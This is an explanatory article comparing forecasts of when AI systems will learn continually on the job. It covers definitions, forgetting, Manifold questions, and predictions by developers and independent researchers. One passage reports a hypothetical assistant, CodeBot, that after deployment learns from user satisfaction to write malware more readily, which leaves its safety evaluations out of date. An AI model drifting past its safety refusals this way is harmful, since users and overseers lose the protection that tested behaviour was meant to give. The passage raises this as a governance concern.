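# Forecasts of when AI systems will learn continually on the job

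## What is being forecast when people predict that AI will learn on the job?

In artificial intelligence, continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use, without the loss of earlier abilities. Researchers also call it lifelong learning or incremental learning. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms interchangeably and observes that existing agents built on large language models (AI systems trained on huge quantities of text) mostly cannot adapt over time. On-the-job learning, the narrower case that interests employers, is continual learning in a particular job from the small amount of feedback that the job supplies.

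People learn on the job all the time. A video editor who joins a small company may spend her first weeks cutting the wrong jokes and picking thumbnails the owner dislikes. After six months she knows his taste, the channel's history and what its audience will sit through, though nobody told her most of this. A language model in the same job starts with far more general knowledge and may do better work on the first day. But it begins its hundredth session exactly as its developer released it. It loses whatever it worked out in the previous ninety-nine unless a person or a piece of software wrote it down.

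Forecasts of when AI systems will learn on the job run from 2026 into the 2030s. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the pace of research, but much of it arises because forecasters are predicting different events. Someone who expects a product next year can agree with someone who expects human-like learning in 2032.

### What a model keeps and what it loses

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn an input text into an output. Individual weights, such as the examples -0.180 and 0.191 in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, mean little to a person reading them. Training sets the weights. The model produces an output, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. During deployment, when customers use the finished model, the arithmetic runs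 but the weights do not change.

The context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, does vary from one moment to the next. It holds the user's instructions, the conversation so far and any files the user has attached. These windows have become large. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* puts the window of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, at about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 25 novels.

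Through in-context learning, a model can improve within a session by using what is in its context window, while its weights stay unchanged. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, gave an example in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. When he writes an essay with a model, passage by passage, its early suggestions are bad, but they become good after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows the model his version. When the session ends, the model loses what it learned about his style. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two stores of knowledge, one in the weights and one in the context window, with no path between them.

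Developers usually carry information from one session to later ones in two ways. One is fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model. Patel could fine-tune a model on a thousand raw transcripts paired with his edited versions, adjusting its weights until its edits resemble his. The other is memory scaffolding, which is software around the model that stores notes, files or skills (written instructions for a kind of task) and feeds them back into later sessions. A note might record that the owner dislikes music under speech, and the model would read it at the start of the next session.

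Notes can leave out important information. When a session outgrows the context window, the coding assistant Claude Code replaces the record with a summary, a step called compaction. Patel complains that Claude Code will then often undo an optimisation the two of them had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it. A model can also make too much of a note. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a stray remark about an apple, which Anthropic's Claude ignores and another model, Kimi K2.5, brings up at every opportunity. The essay reports that newer models handle such notes better.

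Fine-tuning also has low sample efficiency, meaning that the learner improves little per example or per hour of experience. If the owner corrects his editor five times a week, he makes about 130 corrections in six months. A learner that needs ten examples to pick up a preference can acquire thirteen preferences from them, while one that needs a thousand acquires none, even if it performs well in a laboratory with unlimited data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's essay, thinks that people at work learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting from very few cases. He thinks current models are worse at this and at reliably judging their own work, but that both are differences of degree, which existing methods are already narrowing.

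Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on something new. A toy model with two weights, p and q, shows how it happens. On an old task its output is p, and the right answer is 2. On a new task its output is p + q, and the right answer is 5. Training on the old task has left p = 2 and q = 0, so the output on the new task is 3 too low. The model is then trained on the new task alone. The standard training rule changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Both weights affect it equally, so each rises by 1.5, giving p = 3.5 and q = 1.5. The model now gets the new task right, but its output on the old task is 3.5 instead of 2.

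The toy model had enough capacity to get both tasks right, with p = 2 and q = 3. Training on a mixture of old and new examples would have found those values, but training on the new task alone did nothing to keep p from changing. Researchers first saw this effect in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that large language models still suffer from it.

### Why developers freeze the weights

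*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual order of work as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and deploying it. A developer may still update the product by collecting feedback from users for months, fine-tuning a new version on it, and then testing and releasing that version, but learning and use happen at different times.

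The most obvious problem with updating a model's weights on the job is forgetting. A company with millions of customers does not want a model that gets better at one firm's contracts and worse at arithmetic. An update could also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because the weights behind safe behaviour are not separate from those that store everything else.

Cost is a weaker reason than some accounts suggest. Developers can update a model by continuing training from where they stopped, with some older data mixed in to limit forgetting. A reader pointed this out under a Transformer article that says developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material, though the article itself lists such mixing among the workarounds companies use. Updating a model could still cost millions of dollars, according to an Inc. Russia report on work at the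 Georgia Institute of Technology. Serving the result is a further expense, because a personal set of weights for each customer can't share hardware as easily as one set that answers requests from many customers at once. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces this problem by leaving the main model unchanged and training a small set of extra weights on top of it. Each addition takes about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. That makes small personal adjustments affordable, but it does little for large changes of skill.

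Users are also unreliable teachers. If every conversation changed the weights, people with bad intentions could teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning ones could pull it away from its original training through heavy use. Privacy is another problem, because a model that learned from one client's documents might reproduce part of them for another client. Someone can delete a stored file that contains the offending material, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a particular lesson from the weights.

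Finally, a safety test holds only for the version tested. The Oxford initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, it learns from its users. Some push back on refusals by explaining that they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. Because its update rule rewards user satisfaction, CodeBot learns over thousands of conversations to give in more easily. The evaluators' report is then out of date, even though no one attacked the system. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. The abstract of the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out that many methods for making models behave well also assume a single static base model.

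Of these reasons, forgetting and cost are engineering problems that better methods could remove, but the worries about users, privacy and testing would remain even with a perfect learning method. A forecast of when researchers will solve the technical problem therefore differs from a forecast of when companies will switch the feature on.

### Rival criteria

A forecast needs a resolution criterion, an observable condition that decides whether it came true. Patel's is the best known. He gives even odds that by 2032 AI will be able to learn any white-collar job by doing it, "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". For example, after six months as his video editor, an AI should have as deep and usable an understanding of his preferences, channel and audience as a human editor would.

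As worded, the bet concerns only results, so it would not matter whether the AI editor had changed its weights or kept excellent notes. Patel himself doubts that notes could be enough. He compares present practice to teaching the saxophone by letting one pupil try, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next pupil, who has never touched the instrument. In a later essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he says that AIs cannot do whole jobs as competently as people if all they can do is pass text files from one session to the next.

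Greenblatt thinks that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning (training that makes behaviour more likely when reward follows it) would probably be enough for the podcasting tasks Patel describes, and that nobody has yet packaged this as an easy feature. If he is right, an AI might fit the illustration by passing as a video editor years before it satisfied the general clause by learning white-collar jobs in general. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives Patel's reason for insisting on the general clause. A biologist told him that part of her work is to look at slides and decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table answered that one could easily train a model for that. Patel replies that human workers are valuable because they don't need a special training pipeline for each task. He argues that each laboratory prepares its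 slides differently and each job contains a hundred such small judgements, so building a pipeline for every one would cost more than it saved.

The video-editor criterion does not specify who compares the AI with a human editor, or how good that human should be. It describes the goal vividly, but two honest people could look at the same AI editor in 2032 and disagree about whether it met the criterion.

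A 2026 definition of continual learning, written for agents built on language models, sets three conditions. Using the agent must continually produce lasting updates to it, the agent must efficiently gain useful knowledge and abilities from those updates, and it must not catastrophically forget what it could already do. The more fully an agent meets these conditions, the more effective a continual learner it is. Whether it receives lasting updates at all is nearly a yes-or-no question, but it can meet the other two conditions to varying degrees.

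One objection to an earlier wording of this definition was that it seemed to require changes to the weights, and so to exclude a model that writes skill files for itself. The objection matters because such files are already in everyday use. The final version allows updates anywhere in the system, whether in the weights, the context window, stored memories, the surrounding software or the tools. That makes the definition fair to all methods, but it changes what forecasters need to predict. If a file of project notes counts, then a weak kind of continual learning already exists, and forecasts have to say how well AI will learn continually by a given date.

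The third part is problematic because people also forget skills and remain employable. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the aim in a more principled way, as the highest average reward over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on computation. Under this standard, an agent should keep knowledge that will earn reward again and can drop the rest, because storing and searching old knowledge also uses computation. But this definition is no easier to bet on than the three-part one, because nobody can observe an unlimited future.

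Other writers insist on the weights. For the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a chatbot that recalls a user's name from a stored file is looking something up, and only a model whose weights change is learning continually. The most exact version of this view is a question on Manifold, a site where users bet play money and the price of a question serves as a probability: Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* LMArena ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers. The question resolves to yes if, before 1 January 2028, a model meets five conditions:

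1. It ranks among LMArena's top ten at some point while a publicly available version has the learning feature.
2. Ordinary users can reach the feature, so a research demonstration is not enough.
3. The model stores new information in learned parameters, and does not merely receive it as text in the context window.
4. The weights update automatically during or after sessions. Training that someone starts by hand does not count, and neither do weekly batches.
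5. The learning accumulates, so a fresh set of extra weights that replaces the previous set each session does not qualify.

Samuel Knoche, who created the question, added the last two conditions later, after noticing that Google already let customers train LoRA weights for its Gemini 2.5 models and that his original text did not clearly exclude this. The change puts the question at odds with some forecasters' idea of progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the early stages to look like a fine-tuning run every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real work. A weekly run would fail Knoche's fourth condition. It also would not qualify as continual learning by the standard of the blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, which gives the example of a company that falls short because it only incorporates its users'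 successful coding sessions into a new release each month.

The Manifold question is precise, but it sets no condition on how well the model must learn. A top-ten model that automatically and cumulatively stored its users' birthdays in its weights could meet every condition, while an AI that learned the video editor's job perfectly from its own notes would not count, because that knowledge would be outside its weights. Weights are also not always the better place to store knowledge. In the Georgia Tech experiments that Inc. Russia describes, models given extra training on invented news events answered many questions about them well, but sometimes did worse on exact figures, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane, for which looking the number up worked better.

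Small differences in wording can change the odds a lot. In spring 2026, traders gave the 2028 question 57%. A companion question, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, stood at 25% some weeks earlier, although its text sets the same deadline of 1 January 2028. Its traders presumably relied on the title. Thin trading and the weeks between the two readings may explain part of the gap, but quoting either figure without the question's text would be misleading.

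Looser questions define continual learning less clearly. Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* requires a conceptual advance that makes language models better at learning from context, which the weight-based question rules out. Another Manifold question requires a model that can remember facts or skills over a long period like a human, and one of its traders wrote that it was unclear how anyone would know when this had been achieved.

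### Four events that share a name

Naming the predicted events separately clears up much of the confusion. The earliest event is a prototype. In October 2026 Google Research described a method that gives a model a "sleep" phase, during which it moves recent information into longer-lasting weights and rehearses on examples it generates. The evidence comes from four kinds of experiment, including learning new languages in sequence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. The method is a research result that customers cannot yet use in their work.

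A company can sell a product as continual learning without any new science. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory lets clients connect an openly available model to their working software, gather data on the model's performance and retrain it automatically. Harvey and Rogo use the service to train models in contract analysis and company valuation. Sales of such a product don't show whether a model trained this way improves as a new employee does.

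| Event | What has to happen | What would still be open |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Researchers show a system that improves lastingly from experience in an experiment | Whether it works at full scale and in ordinary jobs |
| Product sold as continual learning | Customers can buy or switch on a feature that its seller describes in those terms | How much it learns, and from how little feedback |
| Wide use | Lasting learning from experience becomes a normal part of the leading AI systems that people and firms rely on | Whether it comes near what a person learns in the same job |
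| Human-level learning in any white-collar job | An AI in any office job learns it as quickly and as well as a human recruit | Which mechanism does the work |

Patel's bet belongs in the bottom row. Knoche's question is a strict form of the product row, since it requires public access and a particular mechanism but not wide use or skill. The three-part definition can apply to any row, depending on how efficient the learning has to be. For the middle two rows, a forecast should also specify whether notes count, because both events look much closer if they do than if only changes to the weights count.

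Forecasters disagree about how far apart in time the rows lie. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected that within a year a company would release something called continual learning, and thought that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Kokotajlo expects the later steps to follow much faster, because he thinks AI systems will be doing a large part of the research by then.

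## What have AI developers predicted?

Among the leading developers, people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have predicted the earliest dates for continual learning. Most of what developers say on the subject comes from interviews, so it helps to know the exact words and the question asked.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the problem with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in a Big Technology Podcast episode that premiered on 30 July 2025 (The Singju Post, 2025; Fortune, 2025). Kantrowitz read out Patel's complaint that users are stuck with the abilities a model has out of the box. Amodei first answered that this might not matter much. He imagined a Nobel-winning biologist who could never read a new textbook, and said that ten million of them would still make many breakthroughs. He then said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning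 was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer's quotation omits the "maybe", which makes him sound surer than he was.

He gave no date in that answer but argued from the precedent of reasoning. Two years earlier, he said, reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle, and reinforcement learning had overcome it, with room for the model to write down its working. He suggested a similar approach to continual learning, with an inner loop in which the model learns within a single episode of work and an outer loop in which it learns across many episodes.

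Reasoning is an easier case than learning on the job, though, because a program can check answers to maths problems millions of times, whereas the owner of a video channel corrects his editor a few times a week. Amodei said in February 2026 that his remaining long-run doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel. He was still almost certain that models would succeed at these tasks, because he already saw them applying skills learned on checkable tasks to ones that are hard to check.

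Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further in December 2025 by naming a year. Transformer quotes him as predicting that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". The deadline is clear, but it is unclear whom the solution has to satisfy. An Anthropic engineer might be satisfied with a feature that pleases the company's customers but falls well short of Patel's bet.

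In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel pressed Amodei for dates. Amodei gave three different forecasts within about 15 minutes, and they are easy to confuse.

Dario Amodei said there is "a good chance" that Anthropic will solve continual learning within the next year or two, or by February 2028 at the latest, but he gave no probability. He described the goal as a single model learning on the job. He said the company had a bunch of ideas and explained one, which was to make the context window longer. He might therefore count continual learning as solved if a model could handle six months of work by rereading an enormous record of it, even though its weights would never change.

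Patel also asked in what year he would have no preference between a human video editor and an AI, each with six months' experience of working for him. Amodei had a hunch, which he called more like 50/50, that this would take one to two years, or maybe one to three, which puts the latest date at February 2029. He expected the AI to reach that level by using a computer to go through Patel's old interviews and past edits, read what listeners wrote on Twitter, and question Patel and his staff. He thought unreliable computer use was one of the main obstacles. Scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter. Patel replied that he still hires people for tasks that involve only text. He said a model may do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he has no way to keep helping it improve.

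Either of these two forecasts could come true without the other. An AI might satisfy Patel as an editor by researching him thoroughly without learning much from his corrections, or Anthropic might solve continual learning and still have an AI that uses editing software poorly.

Amodei's last forecast was that "all this" will happen within ten years, by early 2036, and he put the probability at "99%, 95%". He had just been talking about both the editor and a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners and can do digital work through the same interfaces as people. Earlier in the conversation, he had put the chance of that country arriving within ten years at 90%, and said it was hard to go much higher when, for example, someone might invade Taiwan. Going from 90% to 99% would cut the chance of failure from one in ten to one in a hundred,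 so it seems safer to read the higher figure as emphasis. Neither figure is a forecast of continual learning in particular, since Amodei thinks that existing training and in-context learning may be enough for the country of geniuses.

### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may need one or two more big breakthroughs. Speaking with Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, he named continual learning as a candidate, along with better memory, context windows that keep only the important things, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He said scaling up known ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would bet against it.

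Hassabis means something stricter by continual learning than Amodei does. He called Personal Intelligence, a feature Google had just released to make its assistant more personal, "baby steps". Ideally, he said, learning would change the model itself over time, beyond putting a user's data in the context window, but nobody had worked out how to do this yet. He thought DeepMind's best past work on the problem was in games, where its AlphaZero programs learned from scratch, but he did not know whether such methods would work in the messier real world.

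In January 2026, DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, between 2031 and 2036. By May he expected it around 2030 and saw 2029 as a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He may not have changed his mind, because Axios says he "still broadly expects" 2030. He pointed to progress in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, rather than in continual learning.

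Hassabis calls learning almost a defining feature of AGI. If AGI requires continual learning, continual learning must arrive no later than AGI, so someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030 must give continual learning at least a 50% chance by then. This doesn't tell us how much earlier continual learning will arrive, and Hassabis gives no separate date for it. His AGI must also be able to make a discovery like general relativity, create a new genre of art and match the physical skill of an athlete. Continual learning could arrive years before those abilities, or it could arrive last. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* points out that he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" to mean continual learning, which makes it harder to find a date in his interviews.

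The dates from Anthropic and DeepMind are therefore compatible, since Anthropic could solve continual learning at the start of 2028 and AGI could still arrive in 2030, as Hassabis forecasts. Amodei and Hassabis disagree more about how important continual learning is. Amodei expects AI to earn trillions of dollars without it, while Hassabis thinks a system unable to learn isn't general.

Google researcher Ali Behrouz also sounded cautious. He is the lead author of the paper on Nested Learning, a design in which some of a model's weights change quickly and others slowly. Transformer reports that when an investor asked him how far his results went towards continual learning, Behrouz said that what he had explained might be enough, but that he doubted it.

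### OpenAI, Sutskever and the start-ups

According to The Independent, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025 that the next big breakthrough would come when AI gains "infinite, perfect memory", and that OpenAI was working towards this in 2026. An assistant that remembered every detail of its user's life would be very useful, but Patel's doubts about notes would apply to it too.

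In April 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called continual learning "really the thing that we're building" and disagreed that it was a neglected problem off the field's current path (*OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, 2026). His other remarks suggest that he would accept a broad range of methods, and everything he described could happen without changing the model's weights. He said that in-context learning needs much less data than reinforcement learning and expected it to get much better. He wanted AIs that join a company's Slack channels and learn from what they find there. When the interviewer asked whether firms should run reinforcement learning on their own data, he doubted that copying the current training process was the right way to adapt a model.

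The dates in that interview are OpenAI's targets for automating research, not for continual learning. OpenAI was aiming for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a more fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki distinguishes the two by how long the system can work mostly alone and how precisely someone has to specify its task. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post called "Research acceleration" that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. A person doing research alone for months would normally learn a lot from failed experiments, but an AI might manage the same work with careful records, so the March 2028 target doesn't imply that OpenAI expects continual learning by then.

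OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, seems to see less need for a breakthrough than Hassabis does. In spring 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go was settled and that they would reach AGI.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is closer to Hassabis on this point. According to Transformer, he agreed on Patel's podcast, some months after Patel's June 2025 essay, that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. He reportedly expects an AI that learns like a person in five to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045 counting from late 2025. This range is second-hand and very wide, but even its early end comes after Amodei's three years for the video editor end.

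Some founders have built companies around continual learning. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin of Engram want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that it knows a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, the retraining start-up Trajectory promises faster, better and cheaper models right away and, later, systems that improve the more people use them. Rich Sutton of Oak Lab calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

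Such claims are about whether a method works, and they don't imply a date by which AI systems will learn whole jobs. Even if Sutton is right about forgetting, low sample efficiency would still be an obstacle.

The table counts each period from the month in which the speaker gave the forecast.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Event | Period implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2025 | Less difficult than it seems | Continual learning, undefined | None |
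| Douglas, December 2025 | Solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Continual learning, undefined | By the end of 2026 |
| Altman, December 2025 | OpenAI is working towards it in 2026 | Perfect memory of a user's life | No firm deadline |
| Sutskever, late 2025 | Five to 20 years, as reported | An AI that learns like a person | 2030 to 2045 |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Five to ten years | AGI, which includes learning | 2031 to 2036 |
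| Amodei, February 2026 | "Good chance" within a year or two | One model learning on the job, perhaps through longer context | By February 2028 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | About 50/50 within one to three years | An AI video editor as good as a human after six months | By February 2029 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | 95% to 99% within ten years | "All this" | By February 2036 |
| Pachocki, April 2026 | OpenAI is building it | Continual learning, broadly understood | None |
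| Hassabis, May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | AGI, which includes learning | Continual learning by the same date |

### What developers know and what they gain

People inside these companies have evidence outsiders can't inspect. They work with unreleased models, see which experiments fail and know what the next training run will try. Amodei told Kantrowitz that Anthropic doesn't explain publicly why Claude is so good at code, and he declined to give Patel details of most of its ideas for continual learning. According to Transformer, Anthropic's forecasts led some people online to wonder whether its researchers knew something the rest of the field didn't.

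Developers may have based their forecasts on private results, but outsiders can't tell those forecasts from ones based on general optimism. Hassabis also sees plenty of unpublished work, and a month after Douglas's prediction he said the problem remained unsolved.

Insiders can also misjudge the tools they already use. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools, although their output had fallen by about 20%. Amodei replied that the benefit within Anthropic was unambiguous. He estimated that coding models sped up work by 15 to 20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier, and said that a company under such commercial pressure has no time to fool itself. That is a fair reason to trust Anthropic's opinion of a tool its engineers use every day, but a much weaker reason to trust a forecast about research that has not yet succeeded.

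Whether Amodei's forecast about coding came true depends heavily on who judges it. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. In February 2026 he said that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but agreed that it was a very weak criterion. Many people had thought he meant that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers.

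Patel also credits Amodei with correctly predicting, three years earlier, systems that would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel was still unsatisfied, because he had expected any such system to automate large parts of white-collar work. The same could happen with continual learning. Anthropic might announce in 2027 that it had solved the problem, and be correct by its own standard, while Patel kept hiring human editors.

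Predicting that continual learning will arrive soon also helps an AI developer's business. By July 2025 Anthropic had raised almost $20 billion and was competing with far richer companies. Amodei said he had originally pitched investors on efficiency, arguing that Anthropic could do for $100 million what others did for a billion. An investor who believes this has more reason to invest now if the most valuable models are two years away than if they are ten. Predicting an early date also gives Anthropic an answer to an awkward criticism of its current product, access to frozen models.

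Hassabis is openly suspicious of his rivals on this point. He told Kantrowitz that AGI shouldn't become a marketing term for commercial gain, and asked why companies that believed AGI was around the corner would bother with advertising. He also thought it "a bit frothy" for investors to put tens of billions of dollars into new companies with almost no product or research. But his own view suits Google, because a company with many researchers has an advantage if AGI requires breakthroughs beyond scaling, and he cited the depth of Google's research staff as such an advantage. The founders of Engram and Oak Lab likewise need investors to believe that today's models have a serious defect and that a small company can fix it.

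Developers may have motives besides money for stressing early dates. Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms in part to make governments, economists and the public prepare more urgently. Amodei says that he has a duty to warn people. A forecaster who thinks the public is complacent has a reason to stress the early end of his range, even if he sincerely believes in all of it. Amodei does sometimes mention the late end. In July 2025 he gave a 20 to 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years, and said he was fine with people making fun of him if that happened.

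A company's spending may not reveal its forecast, because it also depends on when the company expects revenue. Patel asked why, if Anthropic expected a country of geniuses so soon, it wasn't buying as much computing power as it could. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly revenue would follow. He said the delay might be one or two years, and he could imagine five but doubted it. Anthropic began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year, after growing roughly tenfold annually. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion. But if the company bought computing power on that assumption and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt.

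Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts most of this reasoning in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, although he notes that Anthropic's actions do not seem to fully reflect the optimism of its chief executive, Amodei. The reasoning looks sound, since even a modest chance of ruin justifies restraint. Anthropic's cautious spending is therefore only weak evidence that Amodei privately expects longer delays than he says.

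## What have independent researchers and forecasters predicted?

Forecasters outside the AI companies have less to gain from predicting an early date, but they also see less of the unpublished research. The two best known, Dwarkesh Patel and Andrej Karpathy, expect AI systems to start learning continually on the job in the 2030s. Others think a single breakthrough could make this possible sooner.

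### Has Patel changed his mind?

Patel made his even-odds bet on 2032 in June 2025 and his estimate of another five to ten years that December. In 2026, he described AI systems that, by the end of 2027, would store what they learned from each week's work in their weights. On a quick reading, the 2026 text seems to move his date five years earlier.

When Patel published the first forecast, on 2 June 2025, he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into language models and found it hard to imagine anyone doing so within a few years. He chose 2032 because seven years is a long time in this field; seven years earlier, GPT-1, the first of the models that led to ChatGPT, had only just come out. So his date is based on the general pace of AI research rather than on any particular method.

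Patel's 2032 estimate is the middle of a very wide range. In the June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he argues that AI has advanced because developers increased the computing power of their largest training runs more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, electricity and money will prevent this after 2030. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, and the chance of reaching AGI in any one year would fall. Suppose the chance of human-like learning arriving, if it hasn't already, is 11% in each year from 2026 to 2030 and half that in each later year. The chance that it has arrived would be 30% by the end of 2028, 44% by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2032, but would not reach 75% until about 2045. Even with a median of 2032, someone with these beliefs would have good reason to prepare for 2028, as Patel recommends.

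Patel's December forecast of five to ten more years, or roughly 2031 to 2036, is close to his June forecast of 2032, which falls near the early end of that range. If Patel moved at all, he became slightly more cautious. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* compares continual learning with in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He expected that by 2030 there would be significant progress on continual learning and hundreds of billions of dollars in AI revenue, but that not all knowledge work would be automated.

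Patel also argues that AI companies' spending suggests they expect on-the-job learning to remain poor. The companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, which he says would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. I don't think this follows, because a company that expected the ability in two years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel today. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, rather than again for every customer. His macrophage example is a stronger argument, because general training can't cover skills that only one laboratory needs.

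The 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* is more hopeful. Patel suggests that by the end of 2027, an AI may be able to work alongside a user for a full week, after which the user gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, further training would transfer what the AI learned that week into the base model. He suggests that this kind of experience would by then improve AI more than training before release does.

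Patel did change his mind about methods. He now thinks several ideas ought to work, and he doubts that network design is the main obstacle. One idea is self-distillation, which trains a model to act without certain context as it does when given that context. A more speculative one is to let the AI practice in simulations it builds of its workplace.

Patel's 2027 scenario describes a different event from the 2032 bet. He writes about what continual learning "might" look like and gives no probability. Over six months, his AI video editor would receive only 26 verdicts, although the training would also carry over whatever the AI had worked out during each approved week. The scenario doesn't require the AI to know one channel as well as a human editor would by then.

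Patel still considers low sample efficiency a serious problem. The code editor Cursor has a model that keeps learning which of its suggested edits programmers accept, but it learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all of which teach it the same skill. Patel has not seen a model learn different things for different users this way, because one person's sessions supply too little data. Someone could therefore consistently expect weekly updates in 2027 and still forecast 2032 for the video editor. Patel's optimism about methods might have moved his own 2032 date earlier, but the 2026 essay does not revisit it.

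### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder then working independently, predicted a "decade of agents" in response to people who were calling 2025 the year of agents. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that an agent should be like an employee or an intern. He said current systems could not fill that role because they lacked intelligence, handled images and other kinds of input poorly, could not use computers well and did not learn continually. He thought it would take about a decade to solve all of these problems, which implies a date around 2035.

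Karpathy's ten-year forecast is for everything on the list. Continual learning could arrive in the third year while poor computer use delays the artificial intern until the tenth, or it could arrive last. When Patel asked why he had chosen ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy said he had spent about 15 years watching people in the field make predictions and seeing how they turned out, and that "it just feels like a decade to me".

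Some of that experience came from his own mistakes. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, years before language models were good enough to support one. An agent that presses keys more or less at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Computer-using agents now work better because they start from a language model. Karpathy concludes that researchers have several times tried to build the complete agent before they had the necessary parts. It is reasonable to suspect from this that parts are still missing, but it is little help in predicting how long they will take to find.

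Karpathy thinks one missing part is a stage like sleep, when the human brain distils some of the day's events into lasting memory. Language models have no stage in which they review what happened, generate practice material from it and train on the result. Adding one is difficult because the material a model generates has too little variety. Karpathy says ChatGPT has only about three jokes. Each practice example may look fine alone, but a model that trains on too many of its own examples gets worse. He thinks researchers can solve this problem, though not easily.

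In an interview, Karpathy said he expected a major update to the algorithms by which models learn from rewards, perhaps one that would let a model review its own solutions, and thought that "three or four or five more" were needed. Transformer reported him as saying that the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning, which is misleading because he did not say that these updates would solve it.

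Some of the evidence behind Karpathy's ten-year forecast is also out of date. In October 2025 he had just written nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT, and found that coding agents kept misunderstanding its unusual design. He agreed with Patel that this weakness was one reason for his longer timelines. Five months later, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reported that he had stopped writing code himself. Better coding agents may bring the artificial intern closer, but they are weak evidence about continual learning, since a model can get better at code and still lose what it learned when a session ends. Karpathy does not appear to have published a new date. In May 2026 he joined the Anthropic team that trains Claude's core knowledge and abilities, according to *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (Axios, 2026), so he will make his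 next forecast as an employee of an AI company.

### Is one breakthrough enough?

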